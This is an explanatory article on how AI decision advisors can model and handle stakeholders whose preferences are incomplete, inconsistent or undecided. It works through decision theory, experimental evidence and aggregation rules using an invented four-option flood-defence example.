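# How AI decision advisors should act when stakeholders cannot state coherent preferences

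## What is missing when a stakeholder has no coherent preferences?

An AI decision advisor is an AI system that informs or recommends a choice someone else makes. Its stakeholders are the people whose preferences the advice should serve, such as a patient choosing a treatment or the residents of a town choosing how to protect it from floods. Most formal methods for giving such advice assume that each stakeholder has a utility function, which assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for preferred options. The advisor then only has to predict what each option leads to and report the one with the highest number. But decision theorists have known for decades that these numbers may not exist. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of the standard theory that doesn't assume people can compare every pair of options.

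People now bring choices of this kind to general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew a random sample of conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026. After filtering for unique users, about 639,000 conversations remained. In roughly 38,000 of these (6%), people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job or move far away. Just over half of those conversations were about health or careers. The figure covers only one company's users, and a Claude model classified the conversations. Not all of these people faced hard choices, since some presumably knew what they wanted and lacked only a fact. Still, *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looked for eight roles in the chat histories of 52 volunteers and found that deciding for the user was the most common.

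### An invented example: the flood plan

A hypothetical town must choose one of four flood plans: build a wall, restore a wetland, install pumps or raise its old dykes. An AI advisor has scored each plan from 0 to 100 on three criteria. Higher is always better, so a high affordability score means a cheap plan.

| Plan | Safety | Affordability | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| Wetland | 60 | 60 | 90 |
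| Pumps | 70 | 65 | 40 |
| Dykes | 50 | 50 | 35 |

Nobody in the town disputes the scores, but the residents have not settled how much each criterion should count. After several meetings, they agree only that safety should count at least as much as either affordability or habitat.

Wetland and Pumps both score higher than Dykes on all three criteria. Dykes is therefore a dominated option, meaning that another option matches or beats it on every criterion and beats it on at least one. It cannot come first, whatever weights the residents choose. Each of the other three plans scores highest on at least one criterion.

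The residents' one agreement does not settle whether Wall or Wetland is better. Suppose the advisor multiplies a plan's score on each criterion by a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds up the results. If safety gets all the weight, Wall wins by 90 to 60. If the three criteria get equal weight, Wetland wins by 70 to about 47. Both weightings fit what the residents said. All the weightings that fit are called the admissible weights, and which plan scores higher depends on which of them the advisor uses.

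### What a utility function requires

A preference is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds everything from a single relation, "at least as preferable as", which can be written A ≽ B. A stakeholder strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. If both hold, the stakeholder is indifferent. Two conditions turn these comparisons into a full ranking:

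- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A utility function u represents the ranking if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Such a function can exist only if the ranking is complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "greater than or equal to" is itself transitive, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) explain in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. If a resident cannot compare Wall with Wetland, any numbers the advisor assigns to them will imply a comparison that the resident never made, since one number will be at least as large as the other. If the resident prefers Wall to Wetland, Wetland to Pumps, and Pumps to Wall, the number for Wall would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible.

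For a finite list of options, the two conditions are also sufficient, and we can prove this by constructing the numbers. We assign 1 to the option the stakeholder likes least (or to several, if they tie) and cross it off. We then assign 2 to the least liked of those that remain, and continue until the list is empty. Completeness and transitivity together guarantee that there is always a least liked option to cross off.

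The numbers from this recipe only rank the options. The weighted sums in the flood example also depend on the size of the gaps between scores, because they let a large enough gap in habitat offset a 30-point gap in safety. The usual way to measure such gaps is to ask about lotteries. If a stakeholder is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of C and a one-quarter chance of A, then B lies three quarters of the way up the scale from A to C. A stakeholder who cannot say whether B is better than C is unlikely to find a question about lotteries any easier.

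Whether completeness is a reasonable demand depends on what "preference" means. Some economists identify preferences with choices. Completeness then holds automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, provided that people must choose something. The town "prefers" whichever plan it signs a contract for, even if the council drew lots. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and a judgement can be absent. This matters for an AI advisor that learns what people want from their past choices, because a record of choices alone doesn't show where a judgement was absent.

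### Five situations that look alike

*Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2006) presents preferences as the answers to a long questionnaire about pairs of options. Only three answers are allowed: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I am indifferent. The book lists some replies that the theory excludes, including "They are incomparable", "I have no opinion" and "It depends on the circumstances". An advisor that talks to real people will hear all of these, or just "I can't decide". People may give such a reply in at least five different situations.

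The simplest case is indifference. A council member may regard the Wall and Wetland plans as exactly equally good. Nothing is missing, because the member's preferences are complete and assign both plans the same value. The advisor can recommend either plan without making the member worse off.

In other cases the member prefers neither plan and does not regard them as equally good either, so the options are unranked and completeness fails. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with an elderly mother. The student could know exactly how much each course would achieve and still find neither better. Wang also warns that a conflict between criteria does not show that the stakeholder lacks a preference. Being unranked is a relation between options, not between objectives, and people often easily rank options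 that differ in kind. If the town found a wall that scored 90, 58 and 88, Wetland would still be slightly cheaper and slightly better for habitat, but anyone who puts safety first would readily choose the wall.

A stakeholder can answer every question an advisor asks and still leave the advisor without a ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire of 36 questions, each comparing two of nine holiday packages. Of about 1,300 people who had responded by April 2018, only 15% gave answers with no violations of transitivity, and the median respondent had six inconsistent sets of three packages. Some of the inconsistency came from wording. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the features listed in a different order. Almost everyone called those two equally good, yet a quarter of respondents contradicted themselves when comparing them with a third. Osborne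 and Rubinstein call the questionnaire long and exhausting, so the 15% probably understates how consistent people are about a decision they care about.

This kind of inconsistency can be costly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates this with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. After three swaps, the collector holds the original stamp and is 30 cents poorer.

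A preference can also exist without the advisor knowing it. The council member may have a firm view but not have mentioned it, or may need an hour with the maps to discover it. The same encyclopedia entry calls this uniquely resolvable incompleteness, meaning that observation or reflection would reveal a single ranking. The entry contrasts it with gaps that a person could fill in several ways and gaps that a person cannot fill at all. Its example of the last kind is someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids of Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda. A good question uncovers the ranking if there is only one to find, but if several are possible, the question may help determine which one the person ends up with.

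Finally, the stakeholder may be a group whose members disagree. Take three residents, each with a complete and transitive ranking:

- Ana: Wall, then Wetland, then Pumps.
- Ben: Wetland, then Pumps, then Wall.
- Cleo: Pumps, then Wall, then Wetland.

One way to rank the plans for the town is to place one above another only when all three residents do. Osborne and Rubinstein call this the unanimity rule and note that it is always transitive but may be incomplete. Here it ranks no pair of plans, because the residents disagree about every pair. Majority voting ranks every pair, but the result is a cycle, because Ana and Cleo put Wall above Wetland, Ana and Ben put Wetland above Pumps, and Ben and Cleo put Pumps above Wall. Depending on the rule, the town behaves like a person who cannot compare the plans or like one who contradicts themselves, even though each resident ranks the plans consistently.

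### The small improvement test

Philosophers have a test for telling unranked options from equal ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea back to the decision theorists of the 1950s and gives Joseph Raz's well-known example, in which a person could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that does not seem right. Applied to preferences, the test runs as follows:

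1. The stakeholder prefers neither A nor B.
2. The stakeholder prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A itself.
3. The stakeholder does not prefer A+ to B.
4. So A and B were not equal, and the stakeholder leaves them unranked.

Transitivity does the work. If A and B were level, anything above A would also be above B, which contradicts the third step.

Suppose a contractor finds a way to build the same flood wall for slightly less. This option, Wall+, scores 90 for safety, 32 for affordability and 20 for habitat. It dominates Wall, so everyone prefers it to Wall. The advisor asks two council members who had declined to choose between Wall and Wetland whether they prefer Wall+ to Wetland. The first gives half the weight to safety, half to affordability and none to habitat. On those weights Wall and Wetland tied at 60, and Wall+ scores 61, so this member now chooses Wall+. The second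 member has no view on the weights beyond the town's agreed statement. Wall+ leads Wetland by 90 to 60 if all the weight is on safety, but trails by 47 to 70 if the weights are equal, much as Wall did. The second member still says "neither", so for this member Wall and Wetland were unranked rather than tied.

The improvement used in the test must be small but noticeable, since a person who cannot tell A+ from A will fail the second step for reasons unrelated to B. The advisor should also try improving the other option, because a member with a slight, unspoken leaning towards Wetland would turn down Wall+ too, but would readily take a slightly better Wetland over Wall.

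Even a careful test leaves several explanations open. A member who has a ranking but has not yet worked it out may say "neither" both times, so some philosophers hold that apparently unranked options are comparable and that people do not know how they compare. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects instead that the argument cannot distinguish truly incomparable options from cases where the word "better" is vague, as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but she holds that they are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". The word "unranked" is neutral among these explanations. An advisor need not choose between them to conclude from the test that it should not treat the two plans as tied and let a small saving decide.

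A divided council can also pass the test. If Ana favours Wall and Ben favours Wetland, making the wall slightly cheaper will not change either member's mind, and the council as a whole will again report no preference. The advisor can detect this only by asking each member separately.

### Four possible responses

An advisor that hears "we can't decide" can do four things. It can recommend a single plan. This is harmless if the plans are tied, but otherwise the advisor needs a rule for filling the gap in the ranking. It can offer a shortlist, here Wall, Wetland and Pumps, each of which comes first under some of the admissible weights. It can ask another question, which helps most when a ranking exists but nobody has stated it. Or it can decline to rank the plans and explain why, which may be right for a town like this one, where combining three residents' rankings into one means deciding whose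 view to override.

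## How often do people lack a preference, and how can one tell?

A questionnaire that makes every resident tick either "Wall" or "Wetland" cannot identify residents who have no preference. Most experiments on decision-making have the same defect because they also require an answer.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that a longer record of choices may, in theory, let an observer tell whether a person is indifferent or unable to decide, provided that the choices satisfy a weakened version of the usual consistency condition. Experimenters have mostly tested for this more directly, by giving people a way to avoid answering.

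### Letting people skip the question

People may press an "I don't know" button just to avoid thinking. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) gave participants a financial reason to use it honestly. More than 1,300 people took part online, 639 of them in the main sample. Each question compared two gambles whose payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble first, call the two exactly equal, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

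An algorithm used these rankings to estimate each participant's tastes, and the bonus depended on what the estimate implied about a choice the participant had never faced. The algorithm ignored every question answered with "I don't know". Guessing therefore risked distorting the estimate, but skipping every question would leave no data to base it on.

In the main sample, 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but it accounted for only about 3% of all answers. Those who said it did so on an average of 3.3 questions out of 50. Participants seem to have understood how "I don't know" differed from a tie. When a question compared a gamble with itself, 93% called the two equal and fewer than 1% said they did not know. Participants tended to report ties between gambles with similar payouts, and to say "I don't know" when the payouts were far apart.

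The share of participants who said "I don't know" at least once rose to 76% when the options were more complex. But in this version, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payouts or expressed them in unnecessary algebra. Some of the 200 participants presumably could not work out what the gambles were, which is different from understanding two options and being unable to rank them.

People also report lacking preferences about their own lives. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their life situation with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations. About 26% said at least once that they could not rank them. These answers took longer than others and usually came early in the questioning, so boredom is an unlikely explanation. Burone and Decancq leave open whether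 the respondents found the trade-offs unfamiliar, had not finished forming a view, or faced options that cannot be compared.

### When more information helps

A resident may be unable to choose between Wall and Wetland because they are unsure how likely a severe flood is. Or they may accept the forecast but not know how much safety matters relative to habitat. Economists call the first problem imprecise beliefs and the second imprecise tastes.

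Nielsen and Rigotti found that tastes mattered more. In the main sample, 47% of participants were unsure how likely a verb was. Of these, 43% said "I don't know" to at least one comparison, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with new participants and told them the exact probability, the share who could not rank at least one pair was 37%, almost the same as before. They conclude that, for example, statistics about illness may help a health insurance customer who doesn't know the risk, but won't help one who doesn't know how much risk to accept.

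That result comes from small gambles, and in other settings beliefs alone can leave people without a preference. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) had 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger, with a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone presumably wanted the money, so tastes could not be the problem. The students could bet on one shape or let a random draw choose between the two bets. They also said at what odds they would swap each bet for an ordinary lottery, and they could answer with a range. Halevy and colleagues worked out which combinations of answers were consistent with complete preferences, even for someone who liked to hedge, and 73% of the students gave an inconsistent combination in at least one round. When students chose to randomise, a tie between the bets explained 32% of cases, hedging could explain another 38%, and the other 30%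 fitted neither explanation.

Students found two of the pairs about equally hard to judge, but they hesitated in different ways. They picked the larger of two squares 58% of the time and the larger of two rectangles 55% of the time. For the squares, half of the students reported even odds on both bets, as they would for a tie. Only 18% did so for the rectangles, where they had to weigh two side lengths against each other. Answers that complete preferences could not explain were also more common for the rectangles.

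All of these bets were about facts that could be checked with a ruler. Before offering more data, an advisor should therefore find out whether a stakeholder is unsure about the facts or about what they want. One way is to ask the resident to suppose that the flood forecast is exactly right, and see whether the choice becomes easier.

### Paying to put off a choice

People can also show hesitation by what they do. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Their experiments recreated this situation by offering participants every combination of two or more headsets from a set of five. Some participants had to choose each time. Others could answer "I'm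 not choosing now", which cost them £1 or 50p if that decision later counted.

About 35% of participants who could defer did so at least once. Of those who could defer, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test. After this correction, the figures were 61% and 57%.

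A personality questionnaire offers better evidence that forcing a choice creates inconsistency. Among participants who had to choose, only 47% of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, compared with 70% of the most decisive third. Among those who could defer, the most indecisive third did no worse than the most decisive third (78% compared with 72%). Nielsen and Rigotti found a similar effect with gambles. Transitivity was violated by 4.0% of choices when participants had to choose, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences when they could report a tie or skip the question.

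Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferring a choice does not by itself show that someone's preferences are incomplete. In one of the experiments, participants could try the headsets on before making their final choice, so some may have deferred only to learn more about them. Fifty-eight people in that experiment deferred even when only one headset was on offer, and the analysis excluded them.

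Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, separated ties from indecision by letting participants select several options at once. Someone who found two options equally good could choose both. In one version of the experiment, someone who couldn't decide could also avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. Gerasimou then tested how well different models explained each participant's 50 decisions. Maximising a utility function was the best explanation for 33% of participants, and maximising an incomplete preference was the best for 22%. No model was a good explanation for the remaining 45% or so. An advisor that assumes a utility function would be right about more people than one that assumes an incomplete ranking, but it would still be wrong about most people.

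### Preferences that form during the questioning

The experiments so far have treated a preference as something a person either has or lacks before being asked. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued instead that people often construct a preference while answering, so the format of a question can change the answer even when the options stay the same.

Suppose an advisor leaves habitat aside and compares Wall (90 for safety, 30 for affordability) with Pumps (70 and 65). It can ask a resident to choose between them, or ask what affordability score would make Pumps exactly as good as Wall. A resident who answers 50 must prefer Pumps, which already scores 65, while one who answers 80 must prefer Wall. Anyone with a settled ranking should favour the same option under both methods. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews work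 by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which the two methods gave systematically different results, including a study of two programmes for dealing with a polluted beach.

Nielsen and Rigotti found a simpler kind of reversal in their experiment. Each participant saw the same comparisons in two formats. The first offered ties and "I don't know" as answers, and the second required a choice. When participants strictly preferred one gamble in the first format, they picked the other gamble 14% of the time in the second. These reversals were most common on the questions to which other participants most often said "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two sets of questions. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal gaps in people's preferences that they do not notice. If every reversal counts as a gap, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

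The 98% is probably too high, because a person who slips on one question in twenty has about a 90% chance of at least one reversal over 45 questions. Slips seem to have been common, since participants ranked a gamble that paid more whatever happened first only 89% of the time. Slips explain the correlations less well, because slips made purely at random would not cluster on the questions that other people found hard.

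### Choosing who gets a kidney

Moral choices give people a further reason not to answer, because they may not want the responsibility. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In a pilot with 15 questions, 60 participants had to name a patient, while another 62 could choose to flip a coin. The votes came out as follows:

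| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

Discarding the coin flips, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, does not give the same result as the forced vote. The less popular patient got 17% of the votes when participants had to choose, but would get 11% if an analyst discarded the coin flips and 23% if the analyst split them. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who wanted to flip a coin would have divided roughly 70 to 30 in favour of the more popular patient, a weaker leaning than the rest had.

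McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. They presumably noticed the difference but thought it should not decide who gets the kidney. An advisor that treated their coin flips as a lack of preference would overlook this view about fairness.

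In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models of indecision to 106 participants who had flipped a coin at least once. A model in which people flip when the patients seem about equally deserving was the best fit for 27% of them. Another, in which people flip when both patients have a strong claim, was the best fit for 21%. A third, in which people flip unless one patient is better in every respect, was the best fit for none. All these models assume that each participant has an underlying utility function, so fitting them cannot test whether one exists.

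Even people who give a definite answer may give a different one next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people gave their usual answer 99% of the time when the case was uncontroversial, but only 86–88% of the time when it was controversial. Only five of the 52 people in the analysis never changed an answer to a repeated question. Haste does not seem to be the cause, since people took longer on controversial cases when they departed from their usual answer. They changed their answers most often when the two patients scored about the same on the weights implied by their other answers.

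In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 participants, who changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. Some came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others varied without any clear pattern. Answers can shift when people reconsider whether a feature is relevant. Four people interviewed about similar cases for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) did this while reasoning about the feature, as the constructed-preference view would predict.

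### Slips, changes of mind and missing preferences

A person who picks Wall on Monday and Wetland on Friday may have made a slip, changed their mind, or had no ranking on either day. None of these designs fully separates these explanations. The people who wavered over closely matched patients may have had no ranking, or they may have had a utility function and applied it a little carelessly. Deferral is also hard to interpret. Halevy and colleagues point out that people may defer because their preferences are unstable, because they like to keep their options open, or because they hope to learn something. They also note that Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had no way to teach the algorithm that they would rather randomise.

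The timing of repeated questions can help explain why a resident's answers differ. If the answers agree within each meeting but differ between meetings, the most likely explanation is that the resident changed their mind. If they differ within a single meeting, the resident may be making slips or may have no ranking. The small improvement test can then show whether the plans are merely tied, although frequent slips would make its result less clear too.

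Consistent answers don't prove that a person has a preference either. Nielsen and Rigotti could not rule out that some participants had incomplete preferences but used a private rule of thumb to choose between options they could not compare. A council member who picks the safest plan whenever the choice seems too hard will look rational on a forced-choice questionnaire. An advisor that saw just those answers would conclude that the member cares only about safety.

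## How can preferences be modelled without a single utility function?

A single utility function cannot record that a resident is unable to rank Wall and Wetland, so decision theorists use a set of functions. The advisor keeps every utility function that fits what the resident has said, and ranks one option above another only if all of them agree. If they disagree, it leaves the options unranked.

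### Unsettled tastes, unsettled beliefs, or both

An option's outcome often depends on something unknown, such as whether a severe flood comes. The expected utility of option A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Write EU(A, u, π) for this average when the utility function is u and the probabilities are π. In the standard theory a person has one u and one π, and A ≽ B exactly when

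EU(A, u, π) ≥ EU(B, u, π).

Nielsen and Rigotti set out three ways to weaken this, depending on what the person has not settled:

- Tastes: A ≽ B exactly when the inequality holds for every u in a set U, with π fixed.
- Beliefs: A ≽ B exactly when it holds for every π in a set Π, with u fixed.
- Both: A ≽ B exactly when it holds for every u in U combined with every π in Π.

If each set has only one member, all three reduce to the standard theory.

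The version for tastes goes back to Aumann, whose 1962 theory supplied only part of it. That theory looks for a single function that gives A a higher expected utility than B whenever the person prefers A, and the same expected utility whenever the person is indifferent. As Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, an advisor that maximises such a function always chooses an option to which the person prefers no other. But the function also gives numbers to options that the person leaves unranked, so it doesn't show which pairs the person has left unranked. One of the 1962 theorems was false as stated, but Aumann showed in a 1964 correction that it holds if a finite number of linear functions defines the preference, as four do in the flood example below.

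In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave the conditions under which a set U of utility functions exactly reproduces a preference, including its gaps. The preference can be incomplete, but it must be transitive and must not jump when the odds change slightly. It must also satisfy independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and some third option is at least as good as the same gamble with B instead of A.

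Evren points out that the set U may include functions that score two options equally even though the person strictly prefers one of them. Suppose the contractor offers to plant the banks of the flood wall at no extra cost, which raises its habitat score from 20 to 25. Everyone prefers the planted wall, but a function that puts all the weight on safety scores both walls at 90. An advisor that used only this function could recommend the bare wall.

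The economist Truman Bewley developed the version with many probabilities in the 1980s. Suppose, for this example only, that the residents value the wall at 80 if a severe flood comes and 50 if it doesn't, and the wetland at 40 and 60. The wall then has the higher expected utility only if the chance of a severe flood is above 20%. If the town's engineers can only say that the chance lies between 10% and 30%, the plans are unranked. If better data moved the range to 25–40%, the wall would rank higher, because its expected utility would be higher at every probability in that range.

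Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that people give up the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Without this assumption, *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) explains, people with incomplete preferences might make a series of choices that contradict one another. The drawback is that the same preferences can lead to different outcomes, depending on the status quo. A town that cannot rank the wall and the wetland would keep whichever it had already signed for.

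*Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) combines doubt about probabilities and doubt about tastes in one model. The model gives a precise meaning to the question of whether a resident would find the choice easier if the flood forecast were exactly right. Assuming an exact forecast reduces Π, the set of probability distributions, to a single member and leaves U, the set of utility functions, unchanged, so any remaining gap in the resident's preferences must come from tastes.

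### Why require all of them to agree?

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete preference as the rankings on which a family of complete preferences all agree. This is the same unanimity rule that left every pair of plans unranked for Ana, Ben and Cleo. The formula is the same whether the utility functions belong to three people who disagree or to one person who is undecided, so an advisor should record whose functions they are. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) does this by giving each member of a group a separate set of functions, and describes a member as reserving judgement when two functions in that member's set conflict.

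The opposite of the unanimity rule ranks A at least as high as B if even one function or probability supports it. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares the two rules for sets of probabilities. Requiring the support of only one gives a ranking that is complete but usually not transitive, while unanimity gives one that is transitive but usually incomplete.

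The flood plans show why this rule would be a poor basis for advice. Under it, Wall and Wetland tie because each wins under some admissible weights. The small improvement test exposes the mistake: a taller wall that scores 92 for safety and otherwise matches Wall also ties with Wetland, even though it beats Wall under every admissible weighting.

### The flood plans under every admissible weighting

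Each admissible weighting defines a utility function, the weighted sum of a plan's three scores. There are infinitely many such weightings, but the advisor needs to check only four. The residents agree that safety counts at least as much as affordability and at least as much as habitat, which restricts the weights to a four-sided region. Every weighting in that region is a mixture of the four at its corners, and one plan's lead over another is the same mixture of its leads at the corners. A plan that leads another at all four corners therefore leads it under every admissible weighting. The table gives the totals, with the weights in the order safety, affordability, habitat.

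| Plan | (1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (½, 0, ½) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 90 | 60 | 55 | 46.7 |
| Wetland | 60 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Pumps | 70 | 67.5 | 55 | 58.3 |
| Dykes | 50 | 50 | 42.5 | 45 |

Wall beats Dykes at every corner, though only narrowly when the weights are equal. It does not dominate Dykes, which is cheaper and better for habitat. The one thing the residents agreed on settles the comparison, because it rules out putting all the weight on habitat. With that weighting, Dykes would win by 35 to 20.

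Wall, Wetland and Pumps remain unranked. Wall leads both of the others when only safety counts, but trails Pumps when safety and affordability share the weight and trails Wetland when safety and habitat do. Wetland and Pumps also change places from corner to corner. (Multi-criteria analysts use the same test under the name "necessary preference" when they infer the admissible weights from a person's example judgements.)

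The advisor has to compare the plans under each weighting separately. Wall's totals range from 46.7 to 90 and Dykes's from 42.5 to 50, so the ranges overlap even though Wall scores higher under every weighting. Comparing only the ranges is a cruder test called interval dominance. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows that this test can keep options that the unanimity rule would remove.

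Some problems are harder to check than this one. Evren warns that U may be infinite even with only a few possible prizes. Finding the options that nothing beats is then like finding the efficient policies for a society with infinitely many members.

### Unbeaten is not the same as best for someone

An advisor could shortlist every option that no other option beats under the unanimity rule (maximality), or only the options that come first under at least one admissible utility function or probability (E-admissibility). *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that an option can stay on the broader list even if the probability that favours it is different for each rival. To get onto the narrower list, it must beat all its rivals under a single probability.

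Troffaes gives an example in which the lists differ. A coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%, and nothing more is known. Three of the six options in the example are enough to make the point:

| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected payoff at 28% heads | Expected payoff at 70% heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| Split bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
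| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The sure payment is unbeaten because it is worth more than the tails bet when the chance of heads is 70%, and more than the split bet when the chance is 28%. But it is never the best option, because the tails bet is worth more whenever the chance of heads is below about 41%, the split bet is worth more whenever the chance is above 35%, and those two ranges cover every possibility.

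The gap closes if people can randomise. Someone who takes the tails bet with a one-in-five chance and the split bet otherwise has an expected payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which beats the sure payment. Evren proves a general version of this result. For one broad class of incomplete preferences, if every lottery over the options is available, the unbeaten options are exactly those that are best under some function in the set. Few towns would choose their flood defences by lottery, so in practice the advisor has to decide whether to list every unbeaten option or only those that are best under some function.

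The right list depends on whether the resident's preferences are themselves incomplete or the advisor just doesn't know them fully. If a resident has one true ranking that the advisor hasn't yet learned, an option that is best under none of the candidate functions cannot be the resident's top choice, so the advisor can safely drop it. This reasoning fails if the resident has no such ranking or if the functions belong to different people. For example, a council may want to see a compromise that every member ranks second, even though it is best under none of their functions. In the flood example, the lists happen to agree because Wall, Wetland and Pumps each come first at one or more corners.

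### Four ways to pick a winner

The town must eventually build something, and it can choose a plan by using a completion, which is a rule that turns the incomplete ranking into a full one. The simplest of the many possible completions uses equal weights. The worst-case rule ranks each plan by its lowest total under any admissible weighting, and the best-case rule ranks each by its highest.

Minimax regret instead picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret under a given weighting is the highest total any plan gets under that weighting minus the plan's own total. The largest regret for Pumps is 20 points, which occurs both when only safety counts, where it trails Wall, and when safety and habitat share the weight, where it trails Wetland. The largest regret for Wetland is 30, against Wall, and for Wall it is 23.3, against Wetland. These maximums all occur at corners, so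 the table of totals is enough to calculate them.

| Rule | Wall | Wetland | Pumps | Dykes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.7 | 70 | 58.3 | 45 | Wetland |
| Worst case | 46.7 | 60 | 55 | 42.5 | Wetland |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 23.3 | 30 | 20 | 40 | Pumps |
| Best case | 90 | 75 | 70 | 50 | Wall |

All four rules put Dykes last because the other plans beat it under every admissible weighting. The rules disagree only about the order of the other three plans, which the residents' statements don't rank against each other, and each of these plans wins under at least one rule. An advisor that reports "Wetland" without naming its rule is presenting the rule's result as the town's preference.

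Under minimax regret, withdrawing one plan can reverse the ranking of two others. If the wall contractor withdraws, Wetland's largest regret drops from 30 to 10, because the 30 came from the comparison with Wall. The largest regret for Pumps stays at 20, so minimax regret now selects Wetland over Pumps, although neither plan has changed. Troffaes points out a different weakness in the worst-case rule, which usually selects a single winner even when the decision maker knows nothing at all. If the residents had said nothing about the weights, each plan's worst case would be its lowest single score, and Wetland would still win with 60.

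### Choices one can justify and choices one makes

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, connect the incomplete ranking to the completed one by giving the same person both. The incomplete ranking contains "objectively rational" choices, which the person can convince others are right. The complete ranking contains the choices the person finally makes. These are "subjectively rational", a weaker standard which requires only that others cannot convince the person that the choices are wrong. Gilboa and colleagues add that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", since the stronger standard depends on what people accept as a proof.

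In their model the person knows how good each outcome is but has a set of probabilities instead of one. The ranking of justified choices follows Bewley's unanimity rule. Two axioms connect it to the final ranking:

- Consistency: if the person can justify placing A at least as high as B, the final ranking does so too.
- Caution: suppose B is a sure thing, meaning that its value does not depend on the unknown probabilities. If the person cannot justify placing A at least as high as B, the final ranking places B at least as high as A.

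With some standard conditions, these axioms imply that the final ranking follows the worst-case rule, applied to the same set of probabilities. The flood plans can illustrate why, because weights that sum to 1 work mathematically like probabilities. A level plan, which has the same score on all three criteria, is the counterpart of a sure thing because its total is the same under every weighting.

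1. Wetland's lowest total is 60. Compared with a level plan that scores 59, it is ahead under every admissible weighting, so Consistency places Wetland at least as high.
2. Compared with a level plan that scores 61, Wetland is behind when only safety counts. The council cannot justify placing it as high, so Caution places the level plan at least as high.
3. The same argument works for every level below 60 and every level above it. Since the final ranking is transitive and has no sudden jumps, Wetland must rank exactly with a level plan that scores 60.
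4. By the same steps, Pumps ranks with a level plan that scores 55, and Wall with one that scores 46.7. Wetland therefore comes first.

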